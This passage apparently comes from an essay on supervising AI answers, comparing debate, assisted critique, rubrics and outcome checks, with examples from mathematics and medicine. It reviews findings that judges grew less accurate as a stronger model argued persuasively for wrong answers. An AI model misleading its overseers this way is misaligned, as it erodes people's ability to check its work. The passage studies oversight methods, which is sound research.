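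Debate works only if true arguments tend to win. In experiments that Recchia and colleagues review, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges became less accurate as the model became stronger, because they agreed with it more often. An opponent could expose the weak points in the model's argument, but people may still find the wrong side more convincing. Marro and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that a judge with limited computing power can settle disputes about problems it couldn't solve, but these results don't show that physicians can resist a persuasive misreading of a medical trial.

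Assisted critique requires a narrower judgment. Marro and colleagues propose counting an answer as correct unless a critic points out an error that a judge confirms. The judge doesn't have to understand a 50-page proof to see that a counterexample refutes one of its steps.

They tested this with eight models, which wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered each other's questions and criticized the answers. Other models judged the criticisms, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the cases where those models disagreed. The human work took about 90 hours. When individual models replaced the human judges, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.98), even when the replacement was GPT-3.5, the weakest of them.

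This is encouraging for weak supervisors, but the eight models differed greatly in ability, so their ranking could be correct even if many verdicts were wrong. Responses from a single policy are usually much closer in quality. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well because a short excerpt can often prove an error. Marro and colleagues warn against relying on the method where errors can't be shown this way. In medicine, for example, a physician can look up whether a dose is wrong, but no excerpt from a reply proves that another treatment would have worked better.

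Rubrics and critiques can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The tick rubric gives full marks to a response that recommends ten times the right dose of doxycycline, but a critic can point out the dose and the specialist can check it. Omissions are harder for a critic to demonstrate, because the specialist has to know that the missing advice matters, but a rubric handles them well if its author thought of them. Using both would let specialists concentrate on what an answer needs instead of trying to list every possible error.

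Outcome verification requires the least knowledge of how to treat the disease. Someone who doesn't know why an antibiotic works can still count how many patients recover, but they have to know what counts as recovery. A study that recorded only whether the rash disappeared would miss patients whose infection later affected their joints or heart.
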